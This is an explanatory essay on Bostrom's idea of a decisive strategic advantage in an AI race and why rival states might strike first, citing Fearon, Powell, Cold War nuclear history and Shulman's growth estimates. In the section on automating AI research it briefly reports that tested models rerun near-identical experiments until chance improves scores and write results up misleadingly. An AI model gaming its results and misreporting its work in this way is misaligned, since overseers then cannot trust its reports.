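# Bostrom and Shulman on decisive strategic advantage and the incentive to strike first

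## How a lead in AI could give rivals a reason to strike first

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who at the time directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build AI far more capable than people could turn its head start into lasting control. Part of his answer is that rivals who see such a lead coming may want to attack before it arrives. In long interviews that began in 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Bostrom thanks for help with the book's model of AI races, discussed the related questions of how fast AI could shift economic and military power and how governments might avoid fighting over it.

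A project here may be a company's laboratory, a national programme or a joint effort by several countries. The *leader* is the project or state that is ahead in AI, and the *laggard* is the one closest behind it. A leader with a decisive advantage could shut down its competitors and set up what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, an AI, or a strong set of enforced global norms.

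How likely any of this is depends on the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff lasts days or less, a medium one months to years, a slow one decades or more. Bostrom thought fast or medium more likely, though he did not exclude slow. He wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improving the system

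The effort that goes into improving an AI grows slowly while people supply it. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the *crossover*, each gain in its ability also adds to the effort that goes into the next gain. Unless further improvement gets harder just as quickly, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, a period of rapid growth in AI ability.

### How six months can become decisive

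In most technology races, two factors would tend to close the lead if nothing offset them. The laggard can copy ideas that already work, especially where patents and secrecy are weak, and the leader is more likely to face expropriation, special taxes or an antitrust case.

Bostrom doubts that this help keeps growing as the gap widens. A cyclist who drops too far behind another loses the shelter from the wind. Similarly, a laggard may fall too far behind to adopt the leader's methods, perhaps because the newer ones run only on systems the laggard does not have. The leader may also get better at keeping secrets, particularly if AI systems replace employees whom a rival could hire away or bribe.

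The gap can also widen without any change in secrecy. In Bostrom's example, a project takes one year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. It takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before the laggard, a gap within the range Bostrom finds in past technology races.

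In this scenario, the leader's takeoff begins at month 0. The leader reaches the crossover, when its AI begins to drive its own improvement, at month 9 and strong superintelligence at month 12. The laggard's takeoff begins at month 6 and reaches the crossover at month 15. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the laggard reaches the crossover, though an outsider might well call the race close during the six months when both takeoffs are under way. Bostrom concludes that the leader would then have a decisive advantage, which would give it the opportunity to disable the competing projects for good.

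The length of the final stretch, from the crossover to the finish, matters more here than the length of the whole takeoff. If the leader is L months ahead, the laggard reaches the crossover at month 9 + L, which is before the leader finishes at month 12 whenever L is less than 3. If the lead is two months, the laggard crosses over at month 11 and finishes at month 14. The leader still finishes first, but by then the laggard's AI is already accelerating and will finish only two months later.

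Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion thread for an online reading group on the book, added a point that makes the lead depend even more on those last three months. Before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast, so little separation should build up in that period. Even the full six-month case only establishes a gap in AI ability. Turning that ability into power over a state with an army takes factories, weapons and time, and Bostrom's example includes none of these.

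### Why both sides might attack

Late in the book, Bostrom returns briefly to the race. Two nations are competing to build the first superintelligence, and one is visibly pulling ahead. If the winner takes everything, the nation behind may prefer a "desperate strike" to waiting for defeat. The leader can foresee this and may attack first.

The laggard's move is a *preventive strike*, attacking now because it would be weaker later. The leader's is a *preemptive strike*, attacking because it expects the other side to attack soon. The leader benefits from waiting, so in Bostrom's account only fear of the laggard gives it a reason to fight. Mateusz, who wrote an analysis of AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, describes another motive, which doesn't depend on that fear. A state that already expects to win might still strike to bring its remaining chance of losing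 as close to zero as it can.

How much time rivals have to strike depends on the speed of the takeoff. Bostrom expects a fast takeoff to be over before outsiders hear of it, so they would have to strike before it began, based only on a belief that a project was close. A medium takeoff would give them months to notice and respond, although a government might keep its project secret. In the example above, the laggard's last chance to strike comes before month 12, and presumably well before, since the leader's defences would improve along with its AI. The danger of a deliberate attack therefore looks greatest when the takeoff is fast enough to alarm rivals but slow enough for them to notice it.

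Bostrom writes that a "surgical strike" on the rival's AI project alone might set off a larger war, which could be very bloody between powerful states. Such a strike might also be infeasible if the host country has taken precautions. For instance, a project could spread its staff over many sites and have them work together over encrypted channels, though this would make leaks, defections and kidnappings harder to prevent. He expects much less direct destruction between companies or academic teams.

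Bostrom expects most of the harm from competition to come "not from the smashup of battle but from the downgrade of precaution." He argues that projects in a race spend less on safety, and he also models this tendency formally. The argument about striking first is a minor part of the book, and he doesn't estimate how likely either attack would be.

### The same logic as a commitment problem

He doesn't explain why the two nations don't make a deal. War destroys part of whatever the sides are fighting over, so there should be some division of the undamaged whole that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two main reasons why states may still go to war. They may hide their strength or resolve and so misjudge each other. Even if they understand each other perfectly, they may have no deal that will last, because no authority above them can enforce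 it.

Fearon illustrates the problem of having no enforcer with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings often help in milder conflicts, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been shot can't punish the betrayal later.

When power is shifting, rivals face a *commitment problem*. A deal both sides prefer to war fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie both preventive and preemptive wars. The rising side can promise its opponent a fair share later, but if the shift is large and fast enough, it is, in Powell's words, "certain to want to renege". Its opponent foresees this and fights while it still can.

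These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Bostrom. Suppose the prize is a say over how the world uses advanced AI, and that it is worth 100. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they fought today, the laggard would have a 40% chance of winning, so war is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to the laggard and 60 − 10 = 50 to the leader. War therefore destroys 20 of the 100, and both sides would do better with any deal that gives the laggard between 30 and 50.

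Now suppose the leader wins 75% of the time if it strikes first, and still 60% if it waits and the laggard attacks. Striking is worth 75 − 10 = 65 to the leader, so it will reject any deal that leaves it with less, and the laggard can get at most 35. The range of laggard shares that both sides would accept shrinks from 30–50 to 30–35.

Fearon's general condition for a deal that can hold without an enforcer is

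p(first) − p(second) < c(leader) + c(laggard)

Here p(first) is the leader's chance of winning if it attacks, p(second) is its chance if it waits for an attack, and the two c's are the costs of war as shares of the prize. In the example, 0.15 is less than 0.20, so a deal can hold, but the range of such deals is only five points wide and the two sides could easily miss it. Once the leader's chance from striking first passes 80%, no deal can hold, even though both sides would still prefer many divisions of the prize to fighting. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages probably make war more likely in a few cases, but not by making attack the best move whatever the other side does.

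The deal can fail if the balance of power shifts after the two sides sign it. Suppose they settle on 33 for the laggard, and a year later the leader completes its takeoff and could win almost any war with few losses. Nothing would then stop the leader from cutting the laggard's share to 10, or to nothing. If the laggard expects to end up with less than 30, it does better to attack today. A larger offer does not solve this, because the leader could break a promise of 50 as easily as a promise of 33. Nor can the leader hand over the laggard's share in advance when they are dividing influence over the future.

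The leader has a lot to gain by waiting, since it keeps all 100 if the laggard leaves it alone. If it waits and the laggard attacks, it gets 50, the value of war to it. Let *a* be the chance the leader assigns to an attack. Waiting is then worth 100 − 50*a* and striking is worth 65, so the leader strikes first once *a* exceeds 70%. That threshold is high, but it falls quickly as first strikes become more effective. If a first strike gave the leader a 90% chance of victory, it would be worth 80, and the leader would attack at any *a* above 40%.

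The laggard also has reason to fear a first strike. If the leader attacks first, the laggard has a 25% chance of winning, worth 15, which is half of what it gets by attacking. So each side has a reason to hurry if it suspects the other is about to strike. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's link between the two kinds of war by arguing that a state that does not strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power.

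Neither side in this example makes a mistake or bears the other any malice. A real leader might intend to share. Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might never use a decisive advantage: states seldom gamble everything they have for a chance of more, their leaders are reluctant to take unprecedented and irreversible actions, and conquest is expensive. But he notes that the expense falls as the advantage grows. At the extreme, one nation could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anybody. A laggard's future would then depend on the leader choosing restraint when nothing forced it to.

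### Whether the shift would be large enough

This argument depends on Powell's condition that the shift in power be both large and rapid. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, whose work supplies half of the theory, doubts that the shift would be large enough between nuclear powers. He argues that a leader could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that disarms its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same time, in an operation of many thousands of steps that nobody can test beforehand, against an opponent who can add decoys. A perfect missile shield would push the opponent towards smuggled bombs or underwater drones. He concludes that the prospect of a rival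 reaching AGI first does not warrant preemptive attack.

In the example above, if each side's losses from war rise from 10 to 60, an attack is worth 40 − 60 = −20 to the laggard, which would do better to give up the entire prize than to fight for it. The laggard would also keep the means to hurt the leader after the takeoff, so the leader could not safely take everything.

This seems the strongest reply to the strike argument for a race between the United States and China, but it doesn't fully settle the question because governments act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. The collection's editors stress another contributor Karl Mueller's point that even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could prompt a preventive attack. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees more risk in an intense crisis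 in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

Even against opponents without nuclear weapons, a far stronger state may fail to dominate. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get the political outcome it wanted. A lead can make victory likely and still be much too small to let a country dictate terms to everybody. But to have a reason for preventive war, a lagging state need only expect to lose more from its worsening position than from the war, even if its rival would not gain a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

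### Whether a slower takeoff would do

The other half of Powell's condition is speed, which is also the subject of the main objection to Bostrom's chapter. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection in Grace's 2014 thread. He agreed that a very fast change in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies, which make some countries and firms richer than others without giving anyone control of the world.

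Christiano's reasoning is partly about scale. The discussion began with the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become some 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Diego Caleiro, another participant in the thread, found this too strict because a project might only need to overcome the armies in its way. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a 10,000-fold gain would bring it only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. The most realistic route to dominance he could see was a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research abruptly became what counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely and closely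 tied to whether AI ability itself would jump.

These figures are evidence against a small firm conquering the world, but much weaker evidence against a great power doing so, because a great power starts with a large share of world output and its own army.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for AI forecasting, argued in 2019 that a slower takeoff can still give a decisive advantage. In a comment on the thread, he also defended the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent for a small force taking empires of millions. Local rebels helped the Spaniards, but he thought the comparison still held because an AI could exploit human factions in much the same way. Other commenters attributed the conquests partly to disease.

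Some of the disagreement comes from the word "slow". In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale calls a takeoff of months to years slow, and says it makes a decisive advantage less likely because several projects may be taking off at the same time. Bostrom would call the same takeoff medium, and his six-month example falls within that range. A takeoff lasting decades would be different. If his example took ten years, the leader would reach the crossover at month 90 and finish at month 120. A laggard six months behind would reach the crossover two years before the leader finished. To finish before the laggard's crossover, as in the original example, the leader would need a head start of more than 30 months.

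But growth without jumps can still be steep, so smooth growth does not by itself keep rivals close. Suppose AI-driven capability doubles at a steady rate and the leader stays twelve months ahead. If doubling takes two years, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it takes six months, the ratio is 4, and if it takes three months, the ratio is 16. It is unclear whether a twelve-month lead would last through years of copying and espionage, and how large a ratio the leader would need to overpower a state that is ready to defend itself.

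## What past technology races and the American nuclear monopoly show

Bostrom looked at earlier technology races to estimate how long a lead in AI might last. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, but ideas now spread much faster, so the oldest cases are of little help. He therefore picked six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered militarily or symbolically important during the Cold War. The table gives his dates and rough estimates of the gap between the first country and the second.

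| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
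| Several warheads on one missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that the lag between competing projects is typically a few months to a few years. Since a fast takeoff would be over in less time than that, two projects would almost never go through one at the same time. Several would very probably go through a slow takeoff together, because it would last longer than the typical lag. A medium takeoff could go either way. In past races, espionage and public information often helped the laggard. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten future gaps, but he doubts they will close them, because even a project that can watch its rival closely may need many months to switch to the rival's better method.

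Three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the average of about 26 months isn't typical of them. In Bostrom's one-year takeoff, a leader more than three months ahead finishes before the laggard reaches the crossover, and five of the six gaps are longer than that. If the takeoff took ten years, only three would be long enough.

The dates also depend on which achievement is counted. Bostrom's table puts the Soviet fusion bomb in 1953, about nine months after the American one, but his 36-month gap fits only if the Soviet bomb counted is the more advanced two-stage design of November 1955. He lists the United States as first with the intercontinental missile, which is right for missiles in service, but the Soviet Union flew one over its full range in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did. The one-month gap in human spaceflight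 becomes ten months if only orbital flights count.

We cannot estimate the odds for a seventh race from six hand-picked cases. All six involve the same two governments, each with a huge budget and a strong wish not to lose, and they leave out races in which the second side gave up. In Grace's reading group, Diego Caleiro argued that space projects were largely displays and that weapons make the better comparison. Dropping satellites and human spaceflight would raise the average gap to about 37 months. A larger problem is that none of these technologies did much to speed up its own improvement, so the lead had no tendency to grow in the way Bostrom expects after the crossover.

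He suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI because they need no new physical infrastructure. Two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, appeared in academic work in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s but kept them secret. Rivals can hardly strike at a lead they don't know about.

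### How far apart AI projects were in late 2026

Published estimates of lags in AI fall towards the short end of Bostrom's range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best proprietary ones. He measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

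*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose data outsiders cannot see. Public scores may therefore understate the gap.

It means very little that Raschka's 93-day lag is almost exactly the three-month lead Bostrom's example requires. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it rose to 93 because 29 more days passed, though neither Kimi nor the model it had matched changed.

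During takeoff, a laboratory's lead would depend on the systems it uses for its own research, which may be well ahead of the ones it sells. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. His measure also shows only when the leader passed the laggard's present level, not how fast either will move next. If the leader's AI took over most of the research, the next three months might bring more progress than the previous three years. The leader might also stop releasing its best models, which would keep rivals from studying them or training on their answers.

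Computing capacity is harder to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They inferred how much power the buildings could use from the cooling equipment, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site's capacity equals about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

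Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, but the gap between the main chipmakers is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

No fixed rule converts such a ratio into months. So far, despite China's shortage of chips, its released models have lagged by only a few months, perhaps because laggards can copy and because leaders use much of their hardware to serve customers. Hardware might matter far more after the crossover. A project with 14 times the capacity could put 14 times as many copies of the same AI to work on research, although the research would probably not go 14 times as fast. If so, the hardware gap is more worrying for a laggard than the benchmark gap, though the news usually covers the benchmark gap.

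### The years of the American monopoly

Bostrom's closest historical example of a decisive advantage is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He writes that it may have had such an advantage in military terms, or "been in a position to achieve" one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme and done so if necessary. He names as prominent supporters of launching or threatening a first strike the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who helped shape American nuclear strategy.

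There is good evidence that Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, which is milder than calling for an attack. The philosopher Ray Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948, and none called unconditionally for war. Until late 1947 Russell generally expected the Soviet Union to give in. In a speech that December he said he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it refused, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon.

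Russell lost confidence that the threat would work in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet refusals. In a private letter that May, he again endorsed the threat but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins found no other statement in which Russell supported the threat while expecting it to fail.

Perkins thinks it makes a large moral difference whether the person urging a threat expects it to lead to war. It makes less difference to the country under threat, which has to consider what happens if it refuses. Russell accepted this in a 1959 BBC interview, saying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." When asked in the same interview whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). He left out the condition on which his public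 position had rested.

There is much less evidence that von Neumann favored striking first. Bostrom's source is a Clay Blair article from 1957, the year von Neumann died, which reports him asking why the United States should not bomb the Russians today if it was going to bomb them tomorrow. Bostrom allows that von Neumann may have said this to impress anti-communist hawks in the McCarthy era. If so, he probably said it after the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the remark is weak evidence of what he wanted during the American monopoly.

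Russell's reasoning shows how a leading state can come to want a preventive war. At a London school in November 1948 he set out three alternatives if Soviet aggression continued: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. His argument depended on the American lead running out, whereas in Bostrom's AI race the laggard is running out of time. The years 1945 to 1949 are therefore evidence about whether a leading state will hold back while its advantage is slipping away. They are much weaker evidence about what a laggard will do when it expects never to catch up, since Stalin had good reason to expect that he would.

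### Two offers that failed

The United States also tried a gentler way of using its monopoly. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to give up its nuclear weapons and have a United Nations agency control nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment for cheating.

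Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. Bostrom attributes this to how easily the Soviet Union and its allies could be outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The plan was enforceable because no country could veto sanctions, but that was unacceptable to the weaker side, which would have had to trust an enforcer that its rivals controlled. Another obstacle was that the Americans meant to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet counter-proposal required the bombs to be destroyed first.

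The second offer came forty years later, at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted steep cuts in nuclear arms, but he objected to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. Reagan offered to share the technology so that both countries would be protected against accidental launches and smaller nuclear powers. Gorbachev took this for a trick, because he did not believe the Americans would share their most advanced military research when they would not even share their technology for milking cows.

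Bostrom points out that it made no difference whether Reagan was sincere. The shield did not exist yet, and a later president could have dropped the promise once it did. This is a simple case of the commitment problem. But Reykjavik was a single summit, and the following year the two countries signed a major treaty, the 1987 agreement requiring both to destroy their existing intermediate-range missiles under inspection. That commitment seems to have been much easier to believe than a promise to hand over a future technology. An offer by the leading AI project to share its gains after the takeoff would look more like Reagan's offer than like the treaty.

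### Why the United States did not strike

The United States may not have had a decisive advantage during its nuclear monopoly, so the monopoly's peaceful end does not prove that a leader would not use one. The country owned about 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

In Grace's thread, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have attacked with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon judged that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%,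 but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In mid-1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that believes its monopoly will last another four years is under little pressure to attack. The absence of a strike in 1946 or 1947 mostly reflects a lack of means. The last year or so of the monopoly is better evidence of restraint, but even then a war would have been long and its outcome uncertain. Israel did carry out a preventive strike on a weaker country's nuclear project when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

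Bostrom expects states to be reluctant to gamble. He doubts that a state would risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. This reluctance would have counted against an American strike even if the United States had had more bombs. But it is less reassuring when a government is afraid, since a frightened government may think that doing nothing is also a gamble.

Moral rules can also restrain leaders, whatever they stand to gain. But Russell defended his threat on moral grounds, as a way to prevent a worse war. Leaders who hesitate to take irreversible steps have good historical reason to, since revolutionaries often win power and then fail to produce what they promised.

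Leaders also have to fear their own side. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone who can see this coming has a reason to defend the existing rules. Bostrom adds that by the time a decisive strategic advantage exists, people may have new ways to bind themselves to agreements. These would help conspirators trust one another, and so remove one of the protections everybody else now has.

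The harm that conquest would have caused was probably the main deterrent in the 1940s. The United States would have had to wage nuclear war, and Bostrom calls the harm from that "almost unthinkably large" even during the monopoly. A large enough technological lead would remove most of that harm, and Bostrom adds that the leader might not need force at all, because it could persuade its rivals' populations to give up their weapons. Moral objections might weaken as well, since many of them are objections to the killing. But the lead would have to be far greater than the one the United States had in 1949, and conquering a rival with nuclear weapons would still cause enormous harm unless advanced AI could defeat those weapons.

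## Shulman's estimates of how fast power could shift

Bostrom's one-year example ends with a gap in AI ability. Carl Shulman has tried to estimate how long better AI might then take to lead to more factories, more weapons and a new balance of power. He described a model of this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, and returned to it a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He gave his figures in conversation, and some of them extrapolate well beyond the data he started from.

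### AI that speeds up AI research

Shulman begins by comparing growth in research output with growth in the labour behind it. He cites a study of the chip industry over a period in which the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the labour behind that progress rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing power to just over four of labour, or nearly five to one. If AI did the work, each doubling of computing power would also roughly double the workforce. Only part of that extra labour would be needed to offset the rising difficulty of research, and the rest would make the next doubling come sooner.

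Shulman expects gains from software to come before gains from hardware, because a better program can run immediately on every chip a company owns, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. In 2023 he started from an estimate that software efficiency doubled about every eight months. He thinks the doubling time might fall to four months once AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100%. The improved AI would then raise productivity further, which could bring the doubling time to two months and then one. This could start before AI matches people at everything, because AI can make up for some of its weaknesses by being cheap enough to run thousands of times on one problem.

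Shulman guesses that each software doubling takes 25 to 35% more effort than the one before. If it takes 30% more, AI does all the research, and each doubling also doubles the effort available, then each doubling takes 1.3 ÷ 2 = 65% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next three take 5.2, 3.4 and 2.2 months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take less than two years. If each doubling needed more than twice the effort of the last, progress would slow down.

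By late 2026 there was some evidence that OpenAI was near Shulman's starting threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that do programming work in many steps, finished research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents may not have improved as much as these figures suggest.

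OpenAI's survey of its own researchers comes closer to what Shulman had in mind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, a productivity gain of 67%. But the question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The median researcher would also give up only 30% of the team's computing power, which suggests that computing power is harder to do without than colleagues. If a shortage of chips delays experiments, a 67% gain in labour will speed up research by less than 67%. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists computing power and data from real-world experiments among the limits that could slow progress even if agents overcame their present weaknesses.

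Agents do much worse at whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups were misleading enough that a person would have to check everything. Two newer models also scored below the human method, though they had probably seen it in training.

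Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. Some models did far better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, agree that progress is fast and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye's test is stricter than Shulman's model requires, since his acceleration begins while people still run the projects. Agents that make researchers much more productive but can't replace them would fit the early part of his curve. The fall to two months or one would probably require AI to carry out whole projects reliably, which the tested models could not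 do.

### From software to robots

In the physical stage, Shulman expects AI to rely on people at first because robots are scarce. Manufacturers made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots in 2023. Workers without special training could wear headsets and follow an AI's instructions, and with their help car factories could switch to making robots. American industry made a comparable switch to weapons in the Second World War, though it took several years.

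The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots. This is roughly right, because if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, each robot would weigh 90 kilograms. The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If each works 40 hours a week and a robot works all 168, about 830 million robots would match their hours, and the converted factories could build that many in ten months. This supports Shulman's claim that robots could overtake human hands and feet in less than a year, but only if the year starts after the factories have converted. Weight is also a poor guide to how hard a robot is to build. Shulman says that hands are among the expensive parts, and car factory workers have no experience of making them.

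The robots would then build more factories and more robots, so growth would depend on how long the whole system takes to copy itself. Copying it within a year would raise capital costs about tenfold, because a factory that normally spreads its cost over ten years would have to earn most of it back in one. Shulman expects savings from larger scale, better designs and the replacement of paid human thinking to at least offset this increase. He concludes that the number of robots could double in under a year, and later in months.

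In 2024 Shulman also gave payback times for chips and solar panels. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000. If it did the work of somebody paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running. The best solar panels in sunny places take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. He thinks that another tenfold improvement or so would let solar capacity double in about a month.

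| Quantity | Figure based on data | Shulman's extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double | About 8 months | 4 months, then 2, then 1 |
| Robots made in a year | Hundreds of thousands | 1 billion, from converted car factories |
| Time for the stock of robots to double | None | Under a year, later months |
| Solar power | Panels repay their energy in about 8 months | Capacity doubles in about 1 month |

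A short payback time means that investors would want to expand production, but not that they could do it quickly. The $100 an hour is today's wage for a scarce skill, and it would fall as more chips did the same work. Buyers could probably afford the extra factories. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If its customers had to pay for a second set of factories within a year, prices would rise to about 2.4 times their old level, and a chip would still earn back its price in about a month. But a new chip factory typically takes years to build, and Shulman's timetable depends on AI greatly shortening that time.

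Shulman points to living things as proof that fast copying is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria double within a day, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to double, and that an economy producing computer chips is more complicated than a fly.

Wiblin also asked why economic growth had been flat or falling for fifty years if such an acceleration was coming. Shulman answered that computers still do only a small share of the economy's tasks. So far, each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. He expects this figure to approach 100% as AI becomes able to replace people more widely. This forecast is useful because anyone can check it before robots are in wide use. In 2024 he thought it more likely than not that a transition broadly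 like the one he described would begin within twenty years.

### What a year's lead would be worth

Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that a major power left out of this growth "would be helpless before another one that had undergone it." A year later he told 80,000 Hours that a war with a country only one or two years behind "might be no contest". He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent, putting the casualty ratio at hundreds or a thousand to one, largely because one side had guided weapons a few decades more advanced.

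As with AI ability, the industrial gap created by a one-year lead depends on the doubling time. Suppose two powers start equal and one begins its industrial growth a year before the other. Each power's industry doubles in twelve months, then in six, then every three months. The leader's industry is twice as large as its rival's after one year, eight times as large after two, and sixteen times as large from the thirtieth month on. If the doubling time fell to one month, the ratio would eventually reach 4,096. On the original schedule, the leader's industry would be 256 times as large after three years as that of a rival that never began this growth.

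In this example the leader is only twice as large after a year of growth. A company might be able to keep a software breakthrough secret, but a government can hardly hide the conversion of its car industry. The laggard would therefore have many months to see the shift coming while it still had most of its relative strength. Bostrom's argument about a desperate strike seems to fit this stage better than it fits a secret takeoff inside a data centre.

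The leader might also pull ahead without attacking anyone. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on oceans and Antarctica, and no state owns the asteroids. Shulman suggests that the leader could fill these places with industry that copies itself. Rivals might have the same technology a year later but find little left to claim, so the gap in resources could last indefinitely. Nuclear weapons seem poorly suited to stopping this, since a government would have to threaten mutual destruction over solar panels in the middle of an ocean. A government that expected to become permanently helpless might make the threat anyway.

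### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

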